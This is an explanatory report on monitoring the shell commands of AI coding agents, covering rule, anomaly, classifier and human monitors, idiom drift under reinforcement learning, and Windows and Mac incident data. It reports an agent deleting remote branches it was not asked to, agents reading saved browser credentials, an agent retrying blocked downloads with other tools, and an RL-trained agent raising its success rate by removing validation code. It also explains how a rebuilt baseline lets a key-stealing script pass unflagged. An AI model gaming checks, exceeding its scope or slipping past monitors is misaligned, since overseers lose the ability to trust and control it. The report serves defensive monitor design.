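# Monitoring AI agents whose shell commands differ from those people write

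## How agents use the shell and who checks their commands

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading the results. Agents that write software do much of their work through the shell, a program that runs typed commands. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had opted into logging. Shell commands made up more than 45% of the agents' two million tool calls. The share of shell commands may differ elsewhere, because these developers were early adopters and about 69% of the data came from one product, Anthropic's Claude Code.

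A shell command can list a directory or erase it, so developers and security teams check commands with fixed rules, statistical alarms, other language models, and human approval. Some of these checks are older than AI agents. Their builders designed them for commands typed by people, whether employees or intruders, and agents may not share those people's habits.

### The agent loop

A session begins with a task in ordinary words, such as "fix the failing test". The software around the model, called the harness, combines the task with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows one such request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The request specifies the shell tool, the command `cat README.md` (which prints a file)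 and the directory to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model replies without requesting a tool.

*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides, explains that the model only chooses the next step, while the harness applies policy and routes the call, and the operating system runs the program. Nothing changes on disk until the harness acts, so the natural place to check a command is after the model proposes it and before it runs. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes hooks at this point that let developers attach code to intercept, alter or block a call. If a call is refused, the model receives the refusal as the call's result, then typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

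An agent that tries another method after being blocked can look like an attacker. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), an analysis by the security company Sophos of alerts from its software on Windows machines, describes a session in which Codex tried to download the ordinary Python installer from python.org. Codex used a Windows certificate utility that can also fetch files, and a rule blocked it. It tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to a different built-in transfer tool, which another rule blocked. Defenders had long treated that kind of switch as a sign of a live intruder, because a simple malicious script would have failed instead of switching tools.

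Sophos' software runs on the operating system, outside the agent's loop, so it receives different information than a check inside the harness does. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a user types a two-sentence request to Codex, which then starts six shell processes: a text search, two test runs, a listing of changes and two code checkers. A monitor that watches processes records those six entries but not the request that explains them.

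### What a shell does with a line

Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents*, distinguish the terminal, which only carries text in and out, from the shell, which interprets it. The interpretation takes several steps, and they matter here because the text of a command and the programs that eventually run can look quite different. Take this line:

`grep -i error *.log | sort > "$HOME/errors.txt"`

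GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the manual for the widely used Bash shell, lists the steps Bash follows to run a command. Bash first splits the line into words and operators, respecting quotation marks. The `|` and `>` are operators here because they are not inside quotes. Bash then parses the pieces into commands, in this case `grep`, which searches for text, and `sort`. The `|` between them is a pipe, which feeds the output of the left-hand program into the right-hand one. Bash next performs expansions, replacing `*.log` with the names of all matching files in the current directory and `$HOME` with the path of the user's home directory. Then it handles redirection, opening `errors.txt` to receive the output of `sort` and removing the `>` and the file name from the list of arguments. It starts the programs only after these steps. When they finish, it collects an exit status, a number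 that is zero if the command succeeded.

So `grep` never receives an asterisk. A process log for this line would hold a `grep` entry with, say, `app.log` and `db.log` as arguments and a separate `sort` entry with no arguments. Neither entry would show that the result went into a file. A monitor that reads the proposed text can identify the redirection but not the files the asterisk covers, because those depend on the directory's contents.

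Short scripts widen the gap because the shell doesn't interpret their contents. When a command passes a quoted Python script to the Python interpreter, the shell treats the whole script as a single word and passes it on without parsing it as code. Any file operations in the script then run inside one Python process and follow Python's rules.

### Reading lines 40 to 60

A command idiom is a habitual way of writing a command when several ways would do the same job. To read lines 40 to 60 of a file called `settings.py`, a person might well open it in an editor such as Vim and scroll down. The stream editor `sed`, which filters text without opening a window, does the same job in one line, as does a short Python script.

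| Idiom | Text of the command | What a process log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | `vim settings.py` | `vim` and a file name, for as long as the reader keeps the file open; no line numbers |
| Stream editor | `sed -n '40,60p' settings.py` | `sed`, the line range and the file name; over in milliseconds |
| Python script | `python3 -c "from itertools import islice; print(*islice(open('settings.py'), 39, 60), sep='', end='')"` | `python3` with the whole script as one argument; over in a fraction of a second |

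In every case, the reader gets the same 21 lines and `settings.py` is unchanged. If anything, the editor leaves more of a trace on disk, because Vim normally keeps a temporary swap file beside the original until the reader quits.

Agents have practical reasons to avoid an editor like Vim, which is designed for a keyboard and a screen, while a typical shell tool takes a command and returns text. Each result also lengthens the prompt, as Bolin explains, and the model can take in only so much at once, so printing 21 lines is better than printing three thousand. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) lists the commands one simple agent uses to read source code, including `sed -n`, `cat`, `head`, `tail` and a line-numbering tool. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted 153,496 action commands, of which 29.2%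 used `cat` to write files, 18.3% ran `python3` and 2.2% used `sed`. These figures cover only agents, so they don't measure how far agents depart from human practice.

### Four kinds of monitor

An action monitor is any check that judges an agent by what it does. The harm it is meant to prevent may not involve malice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it oversteps while trying to help, it misjudges what an action will affect, it follows instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or it pursues a goal of its own. In one incident the company logged, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server.

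Rules are the oldest monitors and take the least computation. A rule compares the text of a command, or the name and arguments of a process, with a pattern written in advance. Claude Code, for example, accepts a rule that allows any command beginning with `npm`, a package manager. Whoever writes a rule has to guess how the command will be written, and bases that guess on experience with people. For the file-reading task, a policy could reasonably let the `sed` line through as harmless but hold back the Python one, because a Python interpreter can do almost anything. Anthropic follows similar reasoning in auto mode, in which a classifier approves commands. When a user switches it on, the software drops any blanket permission the user had given to interpreters such as `python`.

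Anomaly detectors keep a baseline of how often different behaviours normally occur and flag departures from it, such as an unusual program, an odd parent process or a burst of activity at three in the morning. A simple detector could score each command by −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of that kind of command in the baseline. If inline Python scripts had made up one command in 10,000 on a company's machines, the script in the table would score about 13 bits. A `sed` command, at one in 100, would score under 7. These scores depend on how common each kind of command is, not on what the command does to `settings.py`. If the detector was installed before agents arrived, its baseline reflects human habits, because it records what employees typed and how fast they typed it.

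A model-based classifier is a language model that reads the proposed command, usually with some of the session around it, and decides whether to let it run. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical to have one frontier agent review another's actions and reasoning. Claude Code's classifier uses only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It now handles most routine approvals for many users. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used it since 14 August 2026 unless the user had chosen otherwise. A capable model can work out that the Python line prints 21 lines and does nothing else. But its sense of what looks normal presumably comes largely from text that people wrote, so a roundabout script may count against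 an agent for its style alone. Anthropic instructs its classifier to evaluate real-world impact over surface text, which suggests that surface text can otherwise influence its decisions.

Human reviewers also check commands. A user who gets a permission prompt sees the command and perhaps a short description, and will spend only a few seconds on them. Someone who knows `sed` understands `40,60p` immediately, but the Python version takes more careful reading, and the reader has to know that Python counts from zero, so 39 means line 40. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely. The 93% alone does not prove carelessness, since most proposals were probably fine, but it does mean that reviewers are used to approving commands.

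Products combine these monitors. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code applies its rules for denying commands or prompting the user before it runs the classifier. A session goes to a human after three denials in a row or twenty in total.

### Why style is free to move

Many agents are trained partly by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. For a coding agent, the reward usually depends on the outcome, such as whether the tests pass. If two training sessions end in the same correct fix, but one read the file with `sed` and the other with Python, both earn the same reward, and the update makes the commands in each more likely. The reward does not depend on whether a person would have typed those commands. An idiom can therefore spread because it fails slightly less often, or because it appeared by chance in early successes.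 Some training methods penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which slows such changes, but the penalty applies to everything the model writes, not specifically to commands. Ordinary testing may also miss the change because, as Bin and colleagues observe, evaluations of terminal agents emphasise final outcomes and reveal the quality of the process unevenly. Agents with similar success rates can still differ enough in how they work for the differences to be studied. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) matched 60 pairs of agent configurations whose success rates on at least 50 shared tasks were within one percentage point of each other, then measured how their workflows differed.

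Idiom drift is a change, over training or between model versions, in how often an agent uses each command idiom, so that its commands become less like what people typically write. A single strange command is not enough to establish drift, which requires comparing the agent's commands over time or between versions.

### False alarms and misses

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks. Its miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Harmless commands normally far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for its classifier, though the miss rate comes from only 52 real cases. At those rates, if an agent ran 100,000 commands in a day and ten were harmful, the monitor would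 block about 400 harmless commands and about eight harmful ones, so roughly one block in fifty would be justified.

Unfamiliar idioms can raise the false-positive rate because the monitor flags harmless commands that look odd. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to catch malicious PowerShell (the Windows command language) that was mildly disguised with a particular string-formatting trick. Agents now produce PowerShell with similar formatting during ordinary work, so Sophos has had to tighten the rule. Its evidence comes from a short sample, with charts covering one week in June 2026, and the company describes the overall shift as "not large yet".

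The miss rate can rise for the opposite reason, when unusual commands become normal. Suppose staff at the company with the simple detector want fewer alerts, so they rebuild its baseline from a month of agent activity in which one command in ten is an inline Python script. The file-reading script now scores about 3 bits instead of 13, and the alerts stop. But a script that copies private keys to an outside server also scores about 3 bits if the detector counts only program and form. A reviewer who has approved a hundred inline scripts that week may miss the harmful one too. Such misses are harder to document than false alarms because they leave no alerts to count. To count them, somebody has to plant harmful test cases or investigate after the damage.

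## Measuring how agents' commands differ from people's

A monitor built around human habits may stop working if an agent's commands differ too much from those habits, and the gap may grow over time. To measure the gap, a team can give people and the agent the same tasks, record the sessions, extract the commands, and compare them by name and by function. To see whether it is growing, the team can repeat the agent's sessions at every training checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) or new release, and compare each set with the original human sessions. Most published studies have done only part of this.

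### From sessions to counts

Agents and people have to be compared on matching tasks, because commands depend on the task. Someone repairing a server cluster types different commands from someone cleaning a spreadsheet, so an agent that spends its week on spreadsheets will look different from the cluster's administrators regardless of its habits.

Comparing agents' commands with people's requires sessions from both, and human sessions are scarcer. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TerminalWorld*, took theirs from asciinema, a public site where people post text recordings of their terminal sessions. They started with 80,870 recordings and ended with 1,530 tasks. For each task, a language model extracted a clean script of the person's commands and wrote an instruction that described the result the person had reached but not how they reached it. An AI agent then built a container (an isolated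 Linux system) in which the script ran, and wrote tests of the end state. A researcher can now give any other agent the instruction alone and compare its commands with the script.

Next the team has to decide what counts as a command. A line with one pipe contains two commands. In a line that uses a wrapper such as `sudo` or `xargs`, the wrapper's name comes before the name of the program it runs. For an inline Python script, a simple parser records `python3` and nothing about what the script opens or deletes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, used a parser that read arguments, redirection and script content as well as names, but they warn that it cannot fully recover operations the shell generates at runtime.

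Sorting commands by function takes more judgement, because one program can do opposite jobs. `cat notes.txt` prints a file, while `cat > notes.txt` overwrites it. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* separated these two uses in 15,389 agent sessions. Of 88,208 uses of `cat`, 49.1% read a file and 50.9% wrote one. With the two separated, read-only commands made up about 47% of those the study classified. Counting every `cat` as a read would have raised that share to about 63%.

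### Two measures of distance

Jaccard overlap compares two sets by dividing the number of items in both by the number of items in either. If a person solves a task with `grep`, `find` and `cat`, and an agent solves it with `grep` and `sed`, they share one command out of four distinct ones, so the overlap is 25%. How often either of them ran each command doesn't affect the result.

Jensen–Shannon divergence does take frequency into account. Let *p* be a command's share of what people run and *q* its share of what the agent runs. For each command, take the average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2. The divergence is then

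JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where each sum runs over all commands and a command with a share of zero adds nothing. The result is 0 when the two sides have identical shares and 1 bit when they have no command in common.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that people and an agent do the same job of finding and reading code:

| Command | People | Agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
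| `grep` | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| `find` | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| `cat` | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| `rg` | 0% | 70% | 35% |
| `sed` | 0% | 30% | 15% |

Each command's share on the side that uses it is twice its share in the average. The base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so each sum comes to 1 and the divergence is 1 bit, the maximum. The commands can also be grouped by what they do. Here, `grep`, `find` and `rg` search, and `cat` and `sed` read. People and the agent both search 70% of the time and read 30% of the time, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the divergence is 0.

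Both results are correct, and they matter to different monitors. A monitor that looks for `grep` by name would miss every search this agent makes, while one that classifies the kind of work the agent is doing would find nothing new.

The score by name also cannot rise above 1. If the next checkpoint uses `rg` 90% of the time and `sed` 10%, the divergence from people by function rises to about 0.05 bits, but the divergence by name stays at 1. A team that tracked only the score by name would conclude that nothing had changed. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one as well would show the change.

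Chance alone also produces some divergence. Two samples of 1,000 uses each, drawn from the same population with 200 reasonably common commands, will typically differ by about 0.07 bits. A simple safeguard is to split the human sessions randomly into two halves, measure the distance between them, and take only larger distances seriously. Each person's sessions should stay in the same half, since one person repeats the same habits all day.

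Neither measure captures syntax, whether applied to names or functions. A one-line inline Python script and an eighty-line one both count as `python3`. To measure idioms in the full sense, a team would also have to record each command's form, such as whether it contains an inline script, how many programs it chains together, and which flags it uses.

### How far agents are from people in TerminalWorld

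Chu and colleagues ran eight models in the same harness on 200 of their tasks, which they had checked by hand. For every task a model solved, they stripped flags and arguments from the commands and computed the Jaccard overlap with the person's script. The median overlap was 21.4%.

That is low, though not quite as low as it sounds. The human scripts for these 200 tasks used about eight distinct commands on average. If an agent used nine distinct commands and shared three with the person, the two would have used fourteen between them, and three out of fourteen is 21.4%.

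One task was to extract login details from a recording of network traffic. The person replayed the recording through `ettercap`, a network security tool, while the agents parsed the file directly with `tshark` and Python. Another task was to modify a disk image. The person created device nodes by hand with `mknod`, while the agents used `fdisk`, `mkfs.ext4` and `mount`, which Chu and colleagues call the standard tools. The person therefore took the unusual route in the disk task. A low overlap means that two routes differ, but finding out which one would surprise an administrator requires a closer look.

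Several features of the comparison probably lower the measured overlap. The cleaning step removed typos, failed attempts and redundant commands from the human recordings, and an earlier filter had discarded sessions that consisted mostly of `ls` and `cat`. Most of the recordings were planned demonstrations by people who already knew the answer. The agents had to explore first, and each extra command they used to do so reduced the overlap. Some instructions also failed to capture the purpose of the original recording. Three of the researchers audited 150 tasks from the full set and judged 90.7% to be faithful to that purpose.

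Other features of the method raise the figure. The researchers excluded recordings that used full-screen editors such as Vim, where people and agents presumably differ most. They also stripped the flags from commands, so using `sed` to print lines counts as a match with using it to rewrite a file. And the figure covers only solved tasks, while a monitor also has to cover failed ones. In 55.3% of failed runs, the agent never tried a specialised tool that the person had used. One agent, asked for a file in the DjVu document format, spent 56 steps assembling the binary structure by hand although two programs for the job were already installed. That session would look very odd in a process log, but the agent probably worked this way because it didn't know about the tools, rather than because of a habit acquired in training.

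The most serious limitation is that only one person did each task. Two experienced administrators' commands might overlap by 60% on these tasks or by 25%. Without knowing that overlap, there is no way to tell how much of the gap between agents and people is ordinary variation between solvers. A team repeating the exercise should record at least two people on every task.

### What agents run most

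Counts from agents alone are easier to find. Shi and colleagues analysed 39,136 commands from 1,270 successful sessions by a DeepSeek model. Three programs, `cat`, `python3` and `ls`, accounted for 69.5% of the commands, and the ten most common for 88.4%. The tasks covered nine broad families, so the reliance on a few programs is not just the result of a narrow assignment.

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* found that agents strongly preferred writing whole files. Commands that write to a file with `cat` or `echo` made up 33.7% of action commands, while `sed`, which can edit a file in place, was rare. A typical file-writing command uses a heredoc, a shell construct that feeds a program a block of text placed inside the command, so the agent delivers an entire source file in one command. People usually write source files in an editor, so a baseline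 built on their behaviour would presumably contain few such commands, and few that run to hundreds of lines.

Both studies used Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model one terminal and no other tool, so every file the agent wrote had to go through the terminal, including those written from inside Python scripts. The 33.7% is therefore not the share of all file writing that agents do through the shell. In a harness with a separate tool for writing files, much of this file writing would not appear in the shell log.

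Agents also tend to inspect before they make changes. In Shi and colleagues' data, 95.6% of successful sessions opened with a turn that only inspected things, and 53.1% of the time, a turn that only changed things was followed by one that only inspected. Command frequencies alone don't capture this ordering, but a team can capture it by applying the same divergence measure to pairs of consecutive commands instead of single ones.

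### Separating the model from the harness and the task

When an agent's commands change after an upgrade, the new model is only one possible cause. The vendor may have rewritten the standing instructions or added a tool in the same release, and users may have started giving the agent different work.

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* provides the cleanest evidence for an effect of the model itself. It had four models solve the same 8,100 tasks in the same harness. The researchers counted turns and measured how often a model had already looked at the file or directory that its action affected.

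| Model | Average turns per task | Actions that followed a relevant look |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.5% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4 | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 6.7 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.3 | 13.4% |

All of these sessions succeeded, so the differences do not come from some models failing more often. When the researchers added two instructions telling Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect files thoroughly before changing anything, its figure rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, about the level of Qwen3.5-Plus. Editing a prompt can therefore change behaviour as much as switching to another company's model.

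Changing the whole harness can have a larger effect. In Chu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 10.6 turns per task in Terminus-2 and 41.5 in Google's own Gemini CLI, with almost the same success rate (55% and 56%). Some of that gap may come from how turns are counted, because Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *OpenForge RL* that harnesses define a "turn" inconsistently. That is a good reason to count commands rather than turns when comparing harnesses.

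Some researchers look for a behavioural fingerprint, a profile of working habits distinctive enough to tell one agent from another. The study described earlier, of 60 matched pairs of agent configurations, is one example. Matching the pairs on success rate removed one confounding factor, since an agent that fails often will repeat itself and backtrack whatever its style. But if the members of a pair differ in both model and harness, this matching can't show which of the two produced the fingerprint.

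To find out whether the model or the harness caused a change, a team can test the old version of each with the new version of the other. Suppose inline Python made up 5% of commands before both were upgraded and 13% afterward. The team reruns a fixed set of tasks and gets 12% with the old model in the new harness, but 6% with the new model in the old harness. Nearly all of the change came from the harness, so retraining the model would be the wrong remedy. The test needs only four batches of runs, one for each combination, and an old copy of both the model and the harness.

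The set of tasks has to stay fixed too, because the commands an agent uses depend heavily on it. The scripts in the full TerminalWorld set use 1,280 distinct commands, and 91% of those commands never appear in Terminal-Bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind. An agent moved from one set to the other would seem to have changed its vocabulary, even if only the tasks had changed.

### What changed under reinforcement learning

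The most detailed record of commands changing during RL is in *CodeScout*, by Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026). They trained small open models to find the parts of a code repository that a bug report concerns. The agent had a terminal and a tool for submitting its answer. Its reward depended on how well the files, modules and functions it named matched those changed in the real fix, and the 14-billion-parameter model also got a bonus for finishing in exactly four turns. The reward did not score the style of the commands, and the researchers had removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that style could change freely.

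Every ten training steps, the researchers extracted the programs that the agent had run. The 14-billion-parameter model at first used a mix of programs, including `grep`, `find`, `wc` and `cat`. After about 200 steps, it used almost only `rg` (ripgrep, a fast search program) and `sed`. A 4-billion-parameter model trained in much the same way ended up using a slightly larger set, chiefly `rg`, `sed`, `cat`, `find` and `xargs`. Reinforcement learning started directly from the base models, without imitation training in between, so the change can be attributed to reinforcement learning.

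Sutawika and colleagues also list the commands the trained models ran on one bug in Django, a web framework. The larger model ran `rg "TruncDate" -t py`, which searches Python files for a name, then used `sed` to print the first 500 lines of the relevant file and ran one more search. A programmer would understand these commands immediately. The smaller model was clumsier, piping `cat` into `sed` although `sed` can open a file by itself. People write redundant pipes too. It also requested lines 501 to 1,000 of a file and got nothing back. Both models found exactly the right places in the code.

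The larger model ended up using a very different mix of commands from the one it started with, but still used them to search and read, much as in the invented example above. Its behaviour also became more uniform, which is different from becoming less human. Uniformity can be measured with entropy, −Σ *q* log₂ *q*, which falls as an agent concentrates on fewer commands, whether or not people favour the same ones. In the invented example, the people's entropy is 1.57 bits and the agent's is 0.88. Sutawika and colleagues suggest that an agent that needs only a few programs could work without access to the full command line, which would help where security matters.

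Yu and colleagues instead studied everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. They trained a model to imitate a stronger model's successful sessions, then applied RL, and compared 100 sessions from before RL with 100 from after it. In the ZeroClaw harness, generic shell calls fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all tool calls, and calls to service-specific tools took their place. Both versions had been through the imitation stage, so the comparison isolates the effect of RL, though the sample is modest and covers only one harness.

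Here RL moved work out of the shell, so a monitor that reads only shell commands covers less of what the agent does. But a call to a named service tool is, if anything, easier to interpret than a free-form script. The result also depended on which tools the harness offered. Two of the other harnesses in the study, OpenClaw and Codex, do not easily accept custom tools, so the researchers had to describe the services to the model in text files. The balance between shell and service calls may well be different in those harnesses.

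*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (Zhu, Karpovich et al., 2025) describes an agent trained at LinkedIn to fix software that would not build. The agent had ten tools, one of which could run any shell command and so do the work of the other nine. Before training, the model behaved like a general developer, finding and reading files, writing a change, running a build and asking for help. After training, 71% of its calls went to the tool that builds and validates the code and 14% to the one that upgrades dependencies. The tasks explain much of this change, since 81% of the errors in the data concerned dependencies, and the agent had also learned to rerun builds that sometimes failed for unrelated reasons. The change can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the trained model had also learned by imitation.

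The researchers then extended training from 1,000 steps to 3,000. The success rate rose to 65%, but the agent achieved this by removing validation code. The company's full system used a language model judge to look for lost test coverage, but the researchers had switched it off for RL and relied on manual spot checks. This is the most harmful change in any of these studies, and the agent could have made it without an unusual command. It had an ordinary tool for writing files. If it used that tool to delete a check, the log would show another routine file write, and neither distance measure would change.

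In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied RL to one model in three existing coding harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, the model's success rate rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. These figures don't show whether the model's commands changed during training, but the design is close to what a study of drift needs. The starting model is the same in every case, the harnesses run unmodified, and the software records exactly what the model generated during training. A researcher could therefore compare the commands at each stage and see whether the same habits emerge in all three harnesses.

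### Whether RL makes commands alien

RL could plausibly lead agents to develop a private dialect. Outcome rewards don't constrain style, and a limit on turns gives an agent a reason to pack more into each command. Over a long enough training run, commands might become dense and idiosyncratic while still working.

A command that breaks the shell's grammar fails, so an agent cannot invent its own notation as it might in free-form notes. This limits how far its commands can drift from those people write, but the grammar still allows nested one-liners, meaningless variable names and scripts inside scripts.

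The studies mostly found that agents narrowed their range of commands or changed how often they used each tool. Sutawika and colleagues' larger model concentrated on two programs that people also use. Yu and colleagues' model shifted from the shell to purpose-built tools. Judging by the tool counts, Zhu and colleagues' agent specialised in the repairs that its training data called for. These changes could cause errors in a monitor that expects agents to use commands in the same proportions as people, but none of them makes the commands unreadable to people.

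This is weaker evidence against the dialect than it may seem, because nobody in these studies measured syntax during training. Sutawika and colleagues counted program names, and the other two teams counted calls to each tool. An agent could keep using `python3` for 18% of its commands while the scripts inside became harder to follow, and none of the three methods would detect the change. The printed Django sessions are reassuring, but they cover a single bug. The models were also small and the training short by the standards of the leading laboratories, whose agents most monitors have to watch.

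A direct test would not be hard to build. A team could train a small language model on commands that people wrote, freeze it, and use it to score an agent's commands at every checkpoint on the same tasks in the same harness. The score would be the average −log₂ *p* per character, in bits. A simple anomaly detector uses the same kind of measure, but on the command's category instead of its text. The team would have to score `sed` commands, heredocs and inline scripts separately, because otherwise a move from `sed` to Python would look like a change in syntax. If the scores rose within each group while the mix of functions stayed level, that would be the first real sign of a dialect.

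## Retuning rules and anomaly detectors for agents

When a new model version changes which commands an agent tends to use, the agent's monitor may produce a stream of false alarms. The people who run the monitor can loosen a rule, raise a threshold, rebuild a baseline or exempt the agents, but any of these can let harmful commands through.

### What agents set off on Windows machines

The fullest public record of agents triggering rules meant for intruders is Sophos's week of Windows data from June 2026. Sophos counted the machines on which activity started by an AI agent had triggered a rule, so a machine with a hundred hits counted once. It sorted the hits by "tactic", using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by purpose. It charted blocking rules, which stop an action, separately from silent rules, which only record it.

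| Tactic | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | under 10% |
| Execution | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | under 5% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | under 5% | 34.0% |

Credential access means getting at stored passwords and keys. Command and control means contact with an outside machine that could be issuing instructions. An agent's ordinary network calls can look like this. A further 4.1% of blocking hits came from a protection mode that stopped programs with a low reputation score. None of the ones Sophos examined appeared malicious.

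The credential rule with the most hits fires when a process uses Windows' encryption service to decrypt logins saved in a browser. GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents, does this as part of automating a browser, and Sophos recorded Claude Code using GStack. In another session, Claude Code closed the browser and started a Python script that read the browser's saved credentials. Cursor, another coding agent, tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not establish why.

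These alarms concern what the agent did, and would be just as justified if it had written the command differently. Only two of Sophos' examples depend on how the command was written. In one, oddly formatted PowerShell set off an old rule, and in the other, Codex tried to download a Python installer with a certificate utility.

The Codex session also shows how one false alarm can lead to more. Blocking the harmless download led Codex to retry and change tools, which looks far more like an intruder's work than the download did.

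Sophos' figures can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate for agents, because Sophos didn't publish a count of the harmless actions that set off no alarm. It didn't publish the number of machines either. The blocking percentages match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73, so the counts may be that small, although many larger totals would round to the same percentages. The data also can't establish a trend, because it includes no earlier week for comparison. Nor does it link the alarms to RL, since Sophos didn't break the hits down by model version, and a model could have learned to download files with a certificate utility from web pages that people wrote.

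### A trusted program with suspicious children

In July 2026, Elastic, which sells security software, investigated a Mac on which Claude Code was running with flags that let it skip permission prompts. Claude Code looks trustworthy as a parent process because it carries its vendor's digital signature and developers use it all day. The shells it started looked more suspicious. On 23 July they polled a login page at a temporary public address until it responded, sent a user name and password, and fetched spending figures. They also opened a reverse tunnel, an outbound connection to a broker that gives a program on the laptop a public web address. They then installed LaunchAgents, files that make macOS start a program automatically, so that the tunnel would restart after a reboot.

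A developer might do all of this, with an agent's help, to reach a private dashboard from elsewhere and check that the link stays up, but an intruder might also do it to keep access to the machine. Elastic found that the records fitted both explanations and did not choose one. Developers and attackers both use the tunnel services involved, which are free and well known, so the destination's reputation did not show which explanation was right.

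No single rule covered the whole sequence. Separate rules fired on the network connections, the LaunchAgents and a search for running processes. Another rule fires whenever an AI tool starts a child process, even a routine one like `git status`, and its alert count had jumped the day before. Elastic treats that rule as background for an investigation rather than as an alarm. It advises analysts to keep alerts on tunnels, exposed credentials and LaunchAgents at high severity, and not to close them automatically just because Claude or Cursor is among the parent processes.

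This is one machine, chosen because it looked suspicious, so it isn't evidence of how common such sessions are. But it does rule out the simplest fix, trusting whatever a known agent starts.

### What masquerade detection found

Long before agents existed, researchers built statistical detectors to find masqueraders (people using somebody else's account) from command histories. They assumed that an intruder would not share the owner's habits.

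For *Computer Intrusion* (2001), Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. They used 50 users as targets and the other 20 as intruders. Each target's first 5,000 commands served as the baseline. The researchers divided the rest into blocks of 100 and inserted blocks from the intruders at random, producing 40 intrusions that made up 4.74% of the data. The people running the detectors did not know where the intrusions were.

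One of the six methods, uniqueness, scored a block by its unfamiliar commands. A command raised the score if the account's owner had never run it, and raised it more if few other users had. Almost half of the distinct commands in the baselines were each run by only one user, although those commands made up only 3% of what people ran. Another method used the order in which commands tended to follow one another, so it could flag familiar commands in an unfamiliar order.

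| Method | False alarms | Intruder blocks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| Order of commands (Bayes one-step Markov) | 6.7% | 30.7% |

The researchers had aimed for 1% false alarms with both of these methods and two others, but all four produced more. When they varied the thresholds afterwards, the best methods missed about 70% of intruder blocks at 1% false alarms and about 30% at 5%. The test was hard because the intruders were ordinary users doing ordinary work and the logs held only command names.

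*Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines* (Maxion and Townsend, 2002) improved detection by 56% on the same data with naive Bayes. This classifier treats each command as independent evidence and compares how likely a block of commands is given the owner's habits with how likely it is given other people's. *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research* (Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo) lists its false alarm rate as 1.3% and its miss rate as 38.5%.

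"Truncated" means that the logs lacked flags, arguments and pipes. Maxion then tested what those details add, using a different set of command histories. Greenberg had collected these from 168 people, ranging from non-programmers to computer scientists, and described them in *Unix Data Description*. Wang, Shadman and colleagues report in *A Novel Keystroke Dataset for Preventing Advanced Persistent Threats* that, with full command lines, the classifier detected 82% of intrusions from blocks of only ten commands. According to Ben Salem and colleagues, the hit rate was more than 15% higher than with truncated lines, which puts the truncated result at about 71%. False alarms also rose, by about 21% of their previous level. Using full command lines was still worthwhile, because the overall cost of errors fell by 30%, according to Wang and colleagues.

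All of these people typed their own commands, and the data had faults. Ben Salem and colleagues note that Schonlau's users may have had quite different jobs, and that the log listed commands in the order they finished rather than the order users typed them. The logic of the method still applies to agents, but these error rates shouldn't be used to predict how well it will work on them.

An agent working under a developer's account statistically resembles a masquerader. Chu and colleagues found that agents' commands overlap only modestly with people's, so a detector trained on the developer's habits would correctly detect that someone else is issuing the commands but wrongly flag this as a problem. Using full command lines would make the detector more sensitive to harmful details, but also to harmless differences in how commands are written.

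Ben Salem and colleagues distinguish masqueraders from traitors, who misuse their own accounts and may behave normally while doing it. A hijacked agent, which follows an attacker's planted instructions, is closer to a traitor because the same model is still writing the commands in its usual style. A detector trained on that style would catch the hijacking only if the harmful task required programs, files or destinations that the agent's normal work does not.

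### When the false-positive rate triples

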